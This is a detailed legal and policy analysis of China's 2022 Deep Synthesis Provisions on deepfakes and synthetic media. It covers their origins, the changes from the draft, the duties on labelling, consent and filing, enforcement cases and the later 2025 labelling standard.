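# China's Deep Synthesis Provisions: the 2022 rules on deepfakes and synthetic media

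## How face-swap videos led to a national rule, 2019 to 2022

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are binding Chinese rules on text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes that people make or edit with AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The heads of all three signed the order on 25 November 2022. The CAC posted the text, whose title is also translated as *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), on its website on 11 December. The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

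The rules grew out of concern about deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen. The word joins "fake" to "deep learning", the branch of AI in which layered neural networks learn from examples. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, gives the most detailed account of where the Provisions came from in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). He writes that the word entered English in late 2017 from the username of someone on the forum site Reddit who had put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films.

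The Provisions grew largely out of concern about face swaps, but they apply to a wider category, deep synthesis, which covers nearly all machine-made content. Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) defines deep synthesis technology as the use of generative algorithms, including deep learning and virtual reality, to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition includes face swaps as well as question-and-answer programs, text-to-speech, music generation and image repair. The article also distinguishes between providers, the organisations or people who offer such services; technical supporters, who supply the technology behind them; and users, who make or spread content with them.

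The CAC led that work throughout. Founded in 2014, it is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and has a second identity within the government. Its main task has always been controlling online content, though reorganisations have since added cybersecurity and data policy. The rules it can issue on its own authority rank fairly low. The legal database China Justice Observer, in its entry *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), classes the Provisions as a departmental rule, the type that ministries and agencies make. Statutes from the legislature and administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, both outrank it. Article 1 accordingly cites three statutes as the basis for the Provisions, including the Personal Information Protection Law, and under Article 2 any statute or administrative regulation that provides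 otherwise prevails.

### A swapped face and the Civil Code

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) uploaded a short clip from *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, a 1994 television series, in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with Yang Mi's. Vice reported that it became a top trending video on Weibo, a large social media platform. Viewers argued over copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI, and within two days the uploader had taken the clip down and apologised, calling the outcry "a warning to all of us". Nearly all the early Chinese newspaper coverage of deepfakes that Sheehan found cited research from the United States. The first state-media article to mention them, in August 2018, described a US military research project on detecting fake video.

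On 20 April 2019, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, took up a second draft of the personality rights part of the country's first Civil Code. This part covers rights including those to name, image, reputation and privacy. Cao (2019), in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed*, reported that the draft now barred anyone from using technology to distort another person's picture or mimic their voice. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator, explained that "some authorities" had warned of harm to national security and the public interest as well as to portrait rights.

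Sheehan treats the clause as a quick response to the video. The timing fits, and he adds that the ministries behind the request had named face-swapping as a problem. But in the explanation Cao quotes, Shen credits the authorities and doesn't mention the video. The personality-rights part had also been before the Standing Committee since August 2018, so legislators already had a draft to which they could add the clause. The video probably helped bring the subject to their attention, but nobody has shown that it did so alone.

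According to NPC Observer's *A Guide to China's Civil Code* (2020), the Standing Committee was still assembling the complete draft code in December 2019, and the full Congress adopted it on 28 May 2020. It came into force on 1 January 2021. Sheehan's date of June 2019 for the formal adoption of the amendments is therefore too early, and the new clause was not yet law when the next face-swap scandal broke or when the CAC wrote its first rules on the subject.

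Article 1019 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) forbids infringing a person's right to their likeness by "falsifying other's image by utilizing information technology". Article 1023 extends the protection, with suitable adjustments, to a person's voice. The injured person has to assert these private rights. In a case summarised by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a court ordered a company to apologise and pay 3,000 yuan for using photos and videos of the plaintiff in face-swapping software without consent. Such a remedy comes after the harm, one plaintiff at a time. It also offers little to viewers deceived by a fake, since the likeness is someone else's.

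### Zao and the rules of November 2019

In August 2019 an app called Zao let anyone with a phone make face-swap videos like Face Change Bro's. According to KrASIA, a technology news site, the user supplied a few selfies, and about ten seconds later the app produced a video with that face on the body of an actor from a film, television show or music video. The South China Morning Post reported that Zao topped Apple's list of free entertainment apps within two days of its debut. WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, soon stopped its users from sharing Zao's clips, citing privacy. Reuters reported in *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) that Zao apologised and said it would not collect biometric information, meaning bodily data that can identify a person.

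Reporters asked the deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about the app. On 18 November 2019 the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator completed rules on online audio and video, the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019). The rules were published on 29 November and took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 banned the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar technologies to make or spread fake news. It also required a conspicuous label on any "non-real" audio or video made with them. Platforms had to deploy technology to detect such material, stop distributing unlabelled material until it was labelled, and correct rumours that users spread with it. Providers had to carry out a security assessment before launching a service that used these technologies and could mobilise the public.

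The 2019 rules outlined nearly all the later requirements, but the CAC needed a second rule because their wording was too vague. They did not define "non-real", so a platform could not tell from them whether a beauty filter or a film's special effects needed a label. They gave the labelling duty to both platforms and users without dividing it between them, and did not specify where a label should go or what form it should take. Sheehan calls the rules a likely "slapdash response" to Zao, although he allows that the vagueness may have been deliberate. Duan, Xu and Wang (2022), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, likewise describe the early rules in *虚拟数字人系列之六* as covering synthesis technology only in general terms.

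The Zao scandal more plausibly explains the speed of the new rules than the decision to regulate, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had begun to study deepfakes months before the app existed. In the CAC's published interview about the rules, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official did not mention Zao and described deepfakes as a risk to political security, public safety and people's rights in a country with 759 million online video users.

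### A technical committee and an order from the Party

That study began in early 2019, when the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The alliance includes companies, universities and government bodies, and a think tank under the MIIT leads it in practice. In its first year the committee worked on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms (the software that decides which posts or articles a user sees) and the automatic detection of illegal content. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for creating or detecting deepfakes. It also began drafting methods for evaluating detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video.

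Most of what is publicly known about this comes from a slide deck that the alliance put online in 2020. According to Sheehan, the slides show that the CAC learned about the technology through the committee. They do not show the committee drafting any part of the Provisions, and its work on deepfakes dealt far more with detection than with legal duties.

The pandemic slowed regulation in the first half of 2020. On 7 December, the Party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025, a long programme of legislation and regulation. It called for the authorities to develop and improve rules for "new technology applications" such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (深度伪造). Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies it as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on these two subjects. The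 CAC later quoted the passage in its explanatory note to the draft of the Provisions. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reprints the note in Chinese beneath an English translation of the draft. Sheehan reads the passage as a victory for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the regulator for both subjects. This is a reasonable guess about who lobbied for the passage.

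### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Thirteen months later the CAC published a draft rule on "deep synthesis" (深度合成). Tencent Research Institute, the policy think tank of the company that owns WeChat, had used the term in the title of a May 2020 report on AI-generated content. Tencent also runs streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business, and stood to gain from the technology in all of them. According to Sheehan, the institute's researchers called it "amateur and unscientific" to label all AI-generated content "deepfakes", and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. They described uses in entertainment, education and health care. They acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but denied that the technology would "erode truth in society" and urged governments not to rush into regulating it.

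Sheehan suggests that this worked too well. In his account, regulators adopted the softer word and with it a much broader idea of what needed regulating, so a rule once aimed at face swaps came to cover written text and image enhancement. In 2023 he wrote that Tencent had "managed to introduce and popularize" the term. He is less certain in the body of the 2024 paper, where he calls the way it entered the drafting "a mystery" and allows that regulators may already have been planning a broad rule.

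Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. Seven months after the report, the Party outline still used "deepfake". The January 2022 draft used "deep synthesis" throughout, and "deepfake" appeared only in the explanatory note. Any causal link between Tencent's report and the change in wording is inferred from this order of events.

The 2019 rules weaken the theory that Tencent's report led the CAC to avoid the word "deepfake". They came out six months before the report, and their articles don't use the word either. The CAC wrote them in technical language about deep learning and virtual reality, and used "deepfake" only in its remarks to the press. It did the same in 2022. It would probably have left the loaded word out of the Provisions whatever Tencent did, though the report may well explain why it chose "deep synthesis" as the neutral term.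 The new name also did little for the draft's image abroad. The legal news site JURIST headlined its story *China prepares to crack down on deepfakes* (2022).

It is less clear whether Tencent's report also influenced the scope of the rules, which widened between 2019 and 2022 from sound and video to text and virtual scenes. The report is one possible source of that change. Another is the CAC's own rule on recommendation algorithms, finished in December 2021, which according to Duan and colleagues already covered generative and synthesis technology. The CAC also had its own reasons to include machine-written text, since it regulates online content in general. But the recommendation rule came after Tencent's report, so the report may have influenced that rule too. Advisers who helped draft the recommendation rule told Sheehan that a magazine exposé about delivery riders had led to its clauses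 on workers, but he cites no such testimony about Tencent. Without it, the rules probably took their term from Tencent's report, but the report is only a possible source of their wider scope.

### How the CAC drafted the rule

In its explanatory note, the CAC gives three reasons for acting. The first is that the Party had called for it, in the 2020 outline and in an earlier call from its 19th Congress for tighter governance of the internet. The second is that "lawbreakers" were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, defame people and impersonate others for fraud, so the authorities needed to draw "red lines". The third is that the CAC wanted to clarify and refine the requirements of earlier rules in a dedicated text that officials could apply, which comes close to admitting that the 2019 rules had been too loose. The note mentions neither Face Change Bro nor Zao, so the link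 from the scandals to the Provisions rests on Sheehan's reconstruction. The omission does not refute his history, since a formal note has every reason to cite the Party's instructions ahead of a viral video.

According to the note, officials prepared the rule by visiting companies, research institutes and universities to learn how they used the technology, and by comparing problems and regulation in China and abroad. They then held seminars at which technical and legal experts debated the rule's structure and main provisions. Sheehan describes how such rules are usually drafted. One CAC bureau leads the drafting, in this case apparently the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, and may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, some of whom draft passages themselves. The text then goes to the other CAC bureaus, and after them to the ministries with an interest in the subject,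 before it is made public.

The CAC published the draft under its own name on 28 January 2022 and invited comments. After public comment, a draft usually goes through revision and another round of discussion among the ministries, during which other agencies agree to co-sign. An agency that oversees part of the subject can ask for changes before it signs, and Sheehan thinks this is most likely how the competition regulator won a clause on monopolies in the recommendation rule. The CAC approved the final text at an internal meeting on 3 November 2022. The MIIT and the MPS, which each have a supervisory role under Article 3, agreed to the text and co-signed it. Most of the bargaining was private, so the best evidence of what changed in those ten months is the wording of the two published texts.

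## What the Provisions require, and what changed from the draft

The Provisions and the January 2022 draft both have 25 articles, and nearly every duty in the final text already appeared in the draft, often under a different article number. The revision mostly changed who owes a duty, when it applies and what happens if it is broken. English versions are least reliable on these points. The unofficial translation in the AGORA document archive, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), differs from the Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text on who receives reports and who must file. Some commercial summaries mix wording from the draft into the final rules.

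### Services, suppliers and users

Article 2 applies the Provisions to anyone who uses deep synthesis technology to provide an internet information service within China. *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, explains that "internet information service" comes from older rules and means providing information to users online. A film studio that uses the technology on its own computers to make an actor look younger therefore probably falls outside the Provisions.

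The definition of deep synthesis in Article 23 changed little from the draft. For images and video, the draft listed face generation and swapping, image enhancement and image repair. The final text adds image generation in general and digital characters. Both lists are open-ended, so the additions probably clarified the scope without widening it. Henry Ajder, an adviser on generative AI, told Tech Monitor that the broad coverage made sense because rules written only for existing tools would soon be out of date.

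The treatment of suppliers changed more. The draft counted a company that supplied the technology as a provider and gave it all of a provider's duties. The final text puts technical supporters in a separate class, with only the duties it assigns to them by name: managing training data, prompting users about consent, reviewing algorithms, assessing security, filing, and cooperating with inspectors. A company that licenses a face-swapping engine to an app no longer has to verify the app's users or label their videos. The revision therefore reduced suppliers' duties, although the new name can make it look as if the CAC had added suppliers to the rules. China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023* still gives the draft's definition, which includes technical support under "provider". The final definitions of both classes also cover individuals, while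 the draft mentioned only organisations.

### Banned content, identity checks and review

Article 6 forbids any organisation or individual to use deep synthesis services to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, or to engage in activities they prohibit, such as endangering national security, harming the country's image, disturbing economic or social order, or infringing other people's rights. The draft listed the banned content, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, false information, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. The final text drops that list, relies on other laws to define what is illegal, and adds the reference to the country's image.

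A second paragraph, also new, bars providers and users from making or spreading "fake news information" (虚假新闻信息). This term appears narrower than the draft's "false information", but the Provisions do not define it. Anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis must use news published by a recognised news source.

Article 7 requires each provider to run internal management systems. The final list of these systems omits two items from the draft, protection of minors and staff training, and adds ethics review, measures against telecom fraud and emergency response. China Briefing nonetheless presents the two omitted items as current duties.

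Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities. The draft did not specify how, but the final text lists the acceptable means: a mobile number, an identity card number, the registration code that Chinese organisations hold, or the state's online identity service. Both versions forbid providers to offer publishing functions to users they have not verified.

Article 10 requires providers to review both users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand, so checks begin before anything is published. Providers must also keep a database of features that help them recognise "illegal and undesirable" information, which covers more than illegal content. They can warn users who produce it, restrict their functions, suspend their service or close their accounts. All of this was in the draft. The final text adds duties to keep network logs, preserve records of each case and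 report promptly to the cyberspace authorities (the CAC and its local offices) and other competent departments. AGORA's copy wrongly names "the telecommunications department" as the recipient of these reports.

Under Article 11, a provider that finds its service has been used to make or spread false information must refute the rumour, keep records and report the matter. The draft already required providers to refute the rumour and notify the authorities. Article 11 still uses the broader phrase "false information", so a provider may have to correct a falsehood that does not count as fake news under Article 6. Article 12 keeps the draft's requirement that providers set up a channel for user appeals and public complaints, and publish its procedures and response times.

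Article 13 requires app stores to check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break state rules. The final text extends this duty to other distribution platforms and adds warnings to the possible measures. In *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse*, the law firm Zhong Lun interprets these platforms to include those that carry mini-programs, which are small applications that run inside a larger app.

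### Training data, consent and security assessments

Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters to keep training data secure and to follow the rules on personal information where the data contains any. The draft also required providers to ensure they handled data lawfully and properly. The final version dropped that sentence, though the Personal Information Protection Law still applies.

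The article's second paragraph covers tools for editing faces, voices and other biometric information. A provider or technical supporter must prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice the user is editing, and to obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The provider need not obtain the consent itself. *New Chinese deep synthesis rules attempt to stamp out deep fakes* (2022), in which the privacy association IAPP relays a newspaper report, wrongly places the duty to obtain consent on the companies. Sheehan and Zhong Lun correctly describe the companies' duty as one to prompt the user.

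The draft placed the duty in the same way. In the Chinese text, the user obtains the consent, though DigiChina's English version above it can give the impression that the provider does. The final text extends the duty from only "significant" editing functions to any editing of biometric information, and it adds technical supporters by name.

This arrangement is weak when the user doesn't intend to ask for consent, because Article 14 doesn't require the provider to demand proof of consent or to block an edit without it. Three other lawyers at Han Kun, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, advise companies to build a separate consent pop-up into the editing process. This works well for people who edit their own faces, but it cannot record the consent of someone who never sees the screen.

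Article 15 requires regular reviews of algorithms. It also requires a security assessment from anyone offering models, templates or other tools that generate or edit biometric information. The same applies to tools for depicting special objects or scenes that may involve national security, the country's image, national interests or the public interest. Companies may do the assessment themselves or hire a professional body. The draft mentioned only editing, not generation, did not refer to the country's image or national interests, and provided only for self-assessment. Article 20, unchanged from the draft, separately requires an assessment when a provider launches a new product or function that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

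### Embedded marks and visible labels

The Provisions use two kinds of marking. Article 16 requires providers to add an embedded mark to everything that people generate or edit with their service, by technical means that do not interfere with use, and to keep logs. The article makes no exception for harmless or obvious fakes. In the draft, the mark's stated purpose was to let providers recognise and trace their own content after publication. The final article omits this purpose and does not specify what information the mark must carry or how well it must survive copying, so even a weak mark might comply.

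Article 17 covers visible labels, and it contains the CAC's largest concession. The draft required a label for five kinds of service, whether or not anyone might mistake the result for something real, and specified where the label had to appear in each.

| Kind of service | Where the draft put the visible label |
|---|---|
| Text that simulates a person, such as automated dialogue or writing | In the note on the text's source, or a similar position |
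| Synthetic or imitated voices | In a reasonable part of the recording, for example as a spoken notice |
| Generated, swapped or manipulated faces and postures | In an obvious place in the image or video |
| Immersive virtual scenes | In an obvious place in the scene |
| Other services that generate or significantly alter content | In a reasonable place |

The final text keeps the five kinds but requires only a conspicuous label in "a reasonable position or area", and only where the service "might cause the public to be confused or misled". For other services, the provider must offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it. In the third kind, the final text replaces the draft's images of "virtual persons" with images of people, which fits a face swap better. AGORA's translation retains "virtual persons".

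How much the new condition excuses depends on how regulators read it. Confusion need only be possible. The provider need not intend it, and no one has to prove that a viewer was deceived. But the Chinese wording applies the condition to the service, while the label goes on the content. A regulator could therefore expect a label on every clip if face-swapping services in general tend to confuse people, or it could judge each clip separately and excuse an obvious joke.

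Xie, Ren and Zhou lean towards applying the test to the service, since they treat face swaps and synthetic voices as services prone to cause confusion. Sheehan's summary applies it to the content. The choice matters when someone uses a cloned voice in a phone call to one victim. The call may deceive no one else, so it is hard to say it misleads "the public", but a voice-cloning service open to anyone easily could.

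The first reading fits the grammar better and is more practical, because a provider rarely knows where a user will post a clip. It would also keep the draft's rule largely intact for realistic faces and voices. The condition would then matter most for the fifth kind of service, "other services", which is broad enough to include music generators and photo enhancers. The draft would have required many of these to carry labels, while the final text exempts those that don't mislead anyone. Rahmat Lim's summary omits the condition, which makes Article 17 look as broad as the draft. The article's scope still matters, because the Cyberspace Administration of China tied the placement rules in its 2025 Labelling Measures to the same paragraph.

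The CAC also removed the draft's requirement that providers stop transmitting content that lacked a required label until someone added one. This may matter little for sound and video, since the 2019 rules, which the Provisions do not repeal, contain a similar requirement. The Provisions contain no replacement for text, still images and virtual scenes.

Article 18 adds a ban that was not in the draft. No organisation or individual may use technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of marking. The ban is difficult to enforce. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, cited by Tech Monitor, warns that re-encoding a file or running it through another AI system can remove a watermark.

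### Filing, inspection and penalties

The draft required every provider to file with the authorities within ten working days of starting its service. Article 19 of the final Provisions limits this duty to providers "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", who must file under the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 19 omits the deadline, but Conventus Law's *Deep Synthesis Not Deepfake* cites Article 24 of those earlier rules as setting the same ten working days.

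Most popular consumer apps would still count despite the narrowing. According to Rahmat Lim, the services that count include forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs, as well as anything else that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people to act. A tool that edits photographs but cannot share them might not count.

Article 19's second paragraph requires technical supporters to file "with reference to" the first. The Chinese text mentions only technical supporters, but AGORA's copy has "providers and technical supporters", which would require every provider to file and so undo the change from the draft. The Chinese text doesn't specify whether all technical supporters must file or only those whose technology could influence public opinion. Rahmat Lim and the Han Kun lawyers apply that limit to both providers and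 technical supporters. This seems the better reading, since "with reference to" would ordinarily carry over the first paragraph's condition. Providers and technical supporters that have filed must prominently display their filing number and link to the public entry.

The draft assigned inspections to the CAC and its local offices, and Article 21 of the final text adds the telecommunications authorities and the police. If officials find a serious information security risk, they may order a provider or technical supporter to suspend information updates, new registrations or other services.

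The draft was more specific about penalties than the final text. It listed twelve provisions, including those on marks and labels. If a provider broke one of them and no law or administrative regulation already set a penalty, the CAC could issue a warning, order a correction and suspend the relevant business in the meantime. If the provider refused to comply, or the case was serious, the CAC would suspend the provider's information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Article 22 of the final text instead refers to "relevant laws and administrative regulations" and calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious.

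Dropping the draft's fine did not necessarily make the rules more lenient, because other laws may allow larger ones. But those laws may not cover a particular duty. The draft's fine was a fallback for such cases, and without it a provider that omits a label risks an administrative penalty only if another law covers the omission. The reference to penalties also covers only providers and technical supporters. A user who removes a label breaks Article 18, but Article 22 provides for sanctions against users only for public order offences and crimes.

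The Provisions also did not create prison terms. Article 22 creates no offence or sentence. It provides that where conduct amounts to a crime, the authorities pursue criminal responsibility according to law, which they could already do before the Provisions took effect. Tech Monitor reported that week that spreading sophisticated images of Xi Jinping as Winnie the Pooh "could now earn you a prison term". *China's New Law Limits AI-Generated Media* more accurately refers to prosecution "under relevant laws". The Provisions may still make prosecution easier, since they require providers to verify identities, keep logs and report illegal content.

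### A face-swap app, step by step

Suppose a company runs an app with a stock of film clips. A user uploads a photograph, and software from a second company puts the face in it on an actor's body. The first company is the provider and the second is a technical supporter.

The provider and the software company must both assess the security of the tool before offering it, because it edits faces (Article 15). If users can share their clips in the app, the provider almost certainly has to file, and the software company probably does too (Article 19). The app store checks for the assessment and the filing before it lists the app (Article 13). A new user then registers with a phone number (Article 9).

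When the user chooses a photograph, the app must prompt them to inform the person in it and obtain separate consent (Article 14). The prompt is a formality for a selfie, but if the photograph shows a colleague, whether the colleague is asked depends on the user's honesty. The user should arguably also seek consent from the actor in the clip, since the software edits the actor's face by removing it, but no ordinary user could do so.

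Courts have dealt with that problem through other laws. On 20 June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided two cases brought by short-video models whose clips an app had turned into paid face-swapping templates. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that the court held the app's operator liable for infringing the models' personal information rights, even though a third company had done the swapping. According to Global Times, the court rejected their claim to portrait rights, which fits the fact that users' faces had replaced theirs. In a later case, reported by Cao (2026) in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*, an actress won on image rights after a short drama put her face on one of its characters.

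Apps also risk infringing copyright. China Justice Observer summarises a case in which a Shanghai court found that a face-swapping mini-program had infringed the rights of the man who filmed 13 of the original videos. An app could therefore display every prompt that Article 14 requires and still owe damages for the clips it uses.

The app's provider must review both the photograph and the finished video before release (Article 10), embed a mark in the video and keep a log (Article 16), and add a visible label if the clip might mislead the public (Article 17). A user's own face in a famous scene may fool nobody, but the provider cannot know whether the next user will upload a politician's, so it is safest to label every clip. A user who erases the label breaks Article 18. If the provider finds out that the clip has started a rumour, it must publish a correction and report the matter (Article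 11).

The provider of a chatbot that only writes text has fewer duties. The chatbot doesn't edit faces or voices, so the consent prompt and biometric security assessment don't apply. The provider must still check users' identities, review prompts and answers, correct rumours, and file if the service could influence public opinion. The labelling rules are harder to apply. People who open a chatbot usually know that a machine is answering, so confusion is likely mainly when the service poses as a person or a user pastes its text elsewhere. The embedded mark is still compulsory, but a mark in a file's hidden data is lost when someone copies out a paragraph, and Article 16 doesn't specify a method for plain text. The rules on training data also fit poorly. Article 23 defines such data as "labelled or benchmark" datasets, which on a literal reading excludes most of the unlabelled text that large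 language models learn from.

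## The Provisions in use after ChatGPT

The CAC had finished the rules on chatbots before the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though they look like a response to it. The three authorities had signed the text five days earlier, and it was published after the release. The January 2022 draft had already listed question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques it covered.

### Why the CAC wrote another rule

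The CAC and six other agencies nevertheless published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August (Latham & Watkins, 2023, *中国人工智能监管新规*).

The most likely reason is that the Provisions deal mainly with a system's output and users, and contain little about how a company builds the system. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft had required providers to guarantee those qualities, which no company training on billions of web pages could have done.

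The Interim Measures also add rules that are particularly suited to chatbots. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as the producer of the content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to remove it and correct the model, for example by further training. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies block foreign services that break the rules. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory testing a model internally.

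The Interim Measures rely on the earlier rules for labels and filing. Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output in accordance with the Provisions, and Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to file with the same algorithm registry. A company with a public chatbot therefore has to comply with both sets of rules.

### The train-crash story in Gansu

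The first detention that reporters linked to the Provisions came in May 2023, before the Interim Measures existed. Zheng reports in *China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news* that police in Kongtong, in the north-western province of Gansu, found an article claiming that a local train accident on 25 April had killed nine people. More than 20 accounts had posted it at the same time on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by Baidu, and it received over 15,000 clicks. Police traced it to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong, searched his home and computer about ten days later, and detained him for using AI to "concoct false and untrue information". They said he had written the story with ChatGPT.

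Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, called this one of the first enforcement actions under the new deepfake law. Zheng's narrower claim, that it was the first publicly known detention since the Provisions took effect, is safer. The police said they had taken "criminal coercive measures", which Hamilton explains are temporary limits on a suspect's freedom. According to press reports, the suspected offence was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

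That offence comes from Article 293 of the Criminal Law, which ordinarily carries up to five years in prison. Since 2013, a judicial interpretation has applied it to people who spread false information online and cause serious public disorder. The police could have detained Hong on the same ground even if he had written every word himself.

The Provisions would have been hard to use against Hong anyway. The ban on fake news in Article 6 has no penalty of its own and covers only people who use services provided within China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Hamilton notes that the police did not describe how Hong got access to it. The labelling duty that Zheng mentions falls on the provider, which was an American company outside the CAC's reach. The Provisions may have made the police keener to publicise the role of AI, but they probably had no legal effect on the case.

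### The algorithm registry

The Provisions have affected companies more regularly through the algorithm registry. Sheehan explains that the CAC created the registry with its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and that the Provisions extended it to deep synthesis providers and their technical supporters.

A guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the four documents a company has to submit: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment of the algorithm, and the text it proposes to make public. The online form also asks for the type of algorithm, the form of the service and the field in which the company uses it. The CAC's public lists give the name of each algorithm, the company, the product, its main purpose and a filing number, but leave out the self-assessment.

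Filing is formally a notification, which the company makes within ten working days after starting its service. Under Article 25 of the recommendation rules, the authorities must accept a complete set of documents within 30 working days. Outsiders have nonetheless treated the lists as permits. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Third CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) describes algorithms that generate dialogue as "authorised" by the CAC, and Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* calls the lists "whitelists".

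Those words misstate the text of the rules but are fairly close to their practical effect. App stores must check for a filing, so a company that waits until after launch to file may have no way to reach its customers. The Interim Measures added a second filing, for the generative AI service itself, which works much more like a licence. According to the Guangzhou guide, the application goes through the provincial internet office to the CAC, which publishes a number once the service has passed.

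The two filings produce separate counts, which are easy to confuse. For deep synthesis algorithms, Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) counts 487 new entries in the list of 5 August 2024, from companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and a few foreign firms such as HP. Feng reports that this was the second-largest batch since the lists began in 2023. The figure covers one batch from more than two years ago, so the total on file must be much higher.

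The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 filings for generative AI services by 31 October 2026, including 133 from the previous two months. Local offices had also registered, under a lighter procedure, 955 applications that call a model someone else had already filed. Services and applications already on the market must display the name of their model and the filing or registration number.

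### From two articles to a technical standard

Articles 16 and 17 required marks and labels without specifying what they should look like. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supplied the details in the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (the Labelling Measures), which it published on 14 March 2025 with the MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the formats. The Measures and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025.

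The Labelling Measures set a fixed place for visible labels on each kind of material, restoring a requirement the CAC had removed from the 2022 draft.

| Material | Place of the visible label | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle, or beside the text on screen | Words, or a small raised "AI" |
| Sound | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | A spoken notice, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short |
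| Images | A suitable position in the image | Lettering at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Video | The opening frame and a suitable place around the player | Lettering of the same minimum height, shown for at least two seconds at the start |
| Virtual scenes | A suitable position in the opening view | Words |

The audio label's rhythm is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained these choices in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He wrote that labels are more intrusive in text and sound than in pictures, so the drafters looked for something brief. They modelled the raised "AI" on the "TM" that marks a trademark. But listeners who don't know the Morse signal will learn nothing from it, and a plain spoken warning would help most in a scam call.

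The standard requires the embedded mark to be an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. The entry records that the content is synthetic and lists its producer and a reference number. When someone uploads the file, the platform has to look for this entry and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no entry but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither an entry nor a declaration but the platform notices other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

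Metadata is a weak form of marking because a screenshot does not preserve it. Yu acknowledges that the industry regards digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself, as more robust. The CAC chose metadata because many small platforms could not manage watermarking, but it allowed stronger protection as an option. To save money, it also required a record of only the last platform that distributed the file, and did not oblige platforms to detect synthetic content. Yu describes the result as "end-to-end traceability", but a file can comply without any record of the platforms that distributed it before the last one.

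Article 9 of the Labelling Measures makes an exception for users who ask for a copy without a visible label and accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider may supply the copy but must keep a record for at least six months. This helps film editors and advertisers, who need unlabelled footage, but it relies on users' honesty to add the visible label, as Article 14 of the Provisions does for obtaining consent.

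### How much material carries a label

Yu gives the CAC's preliminary figures for the first four months. The main generating services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, added labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content, and distribution platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million. People never post most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the gap between the two numbers isn't evidence of evasion.

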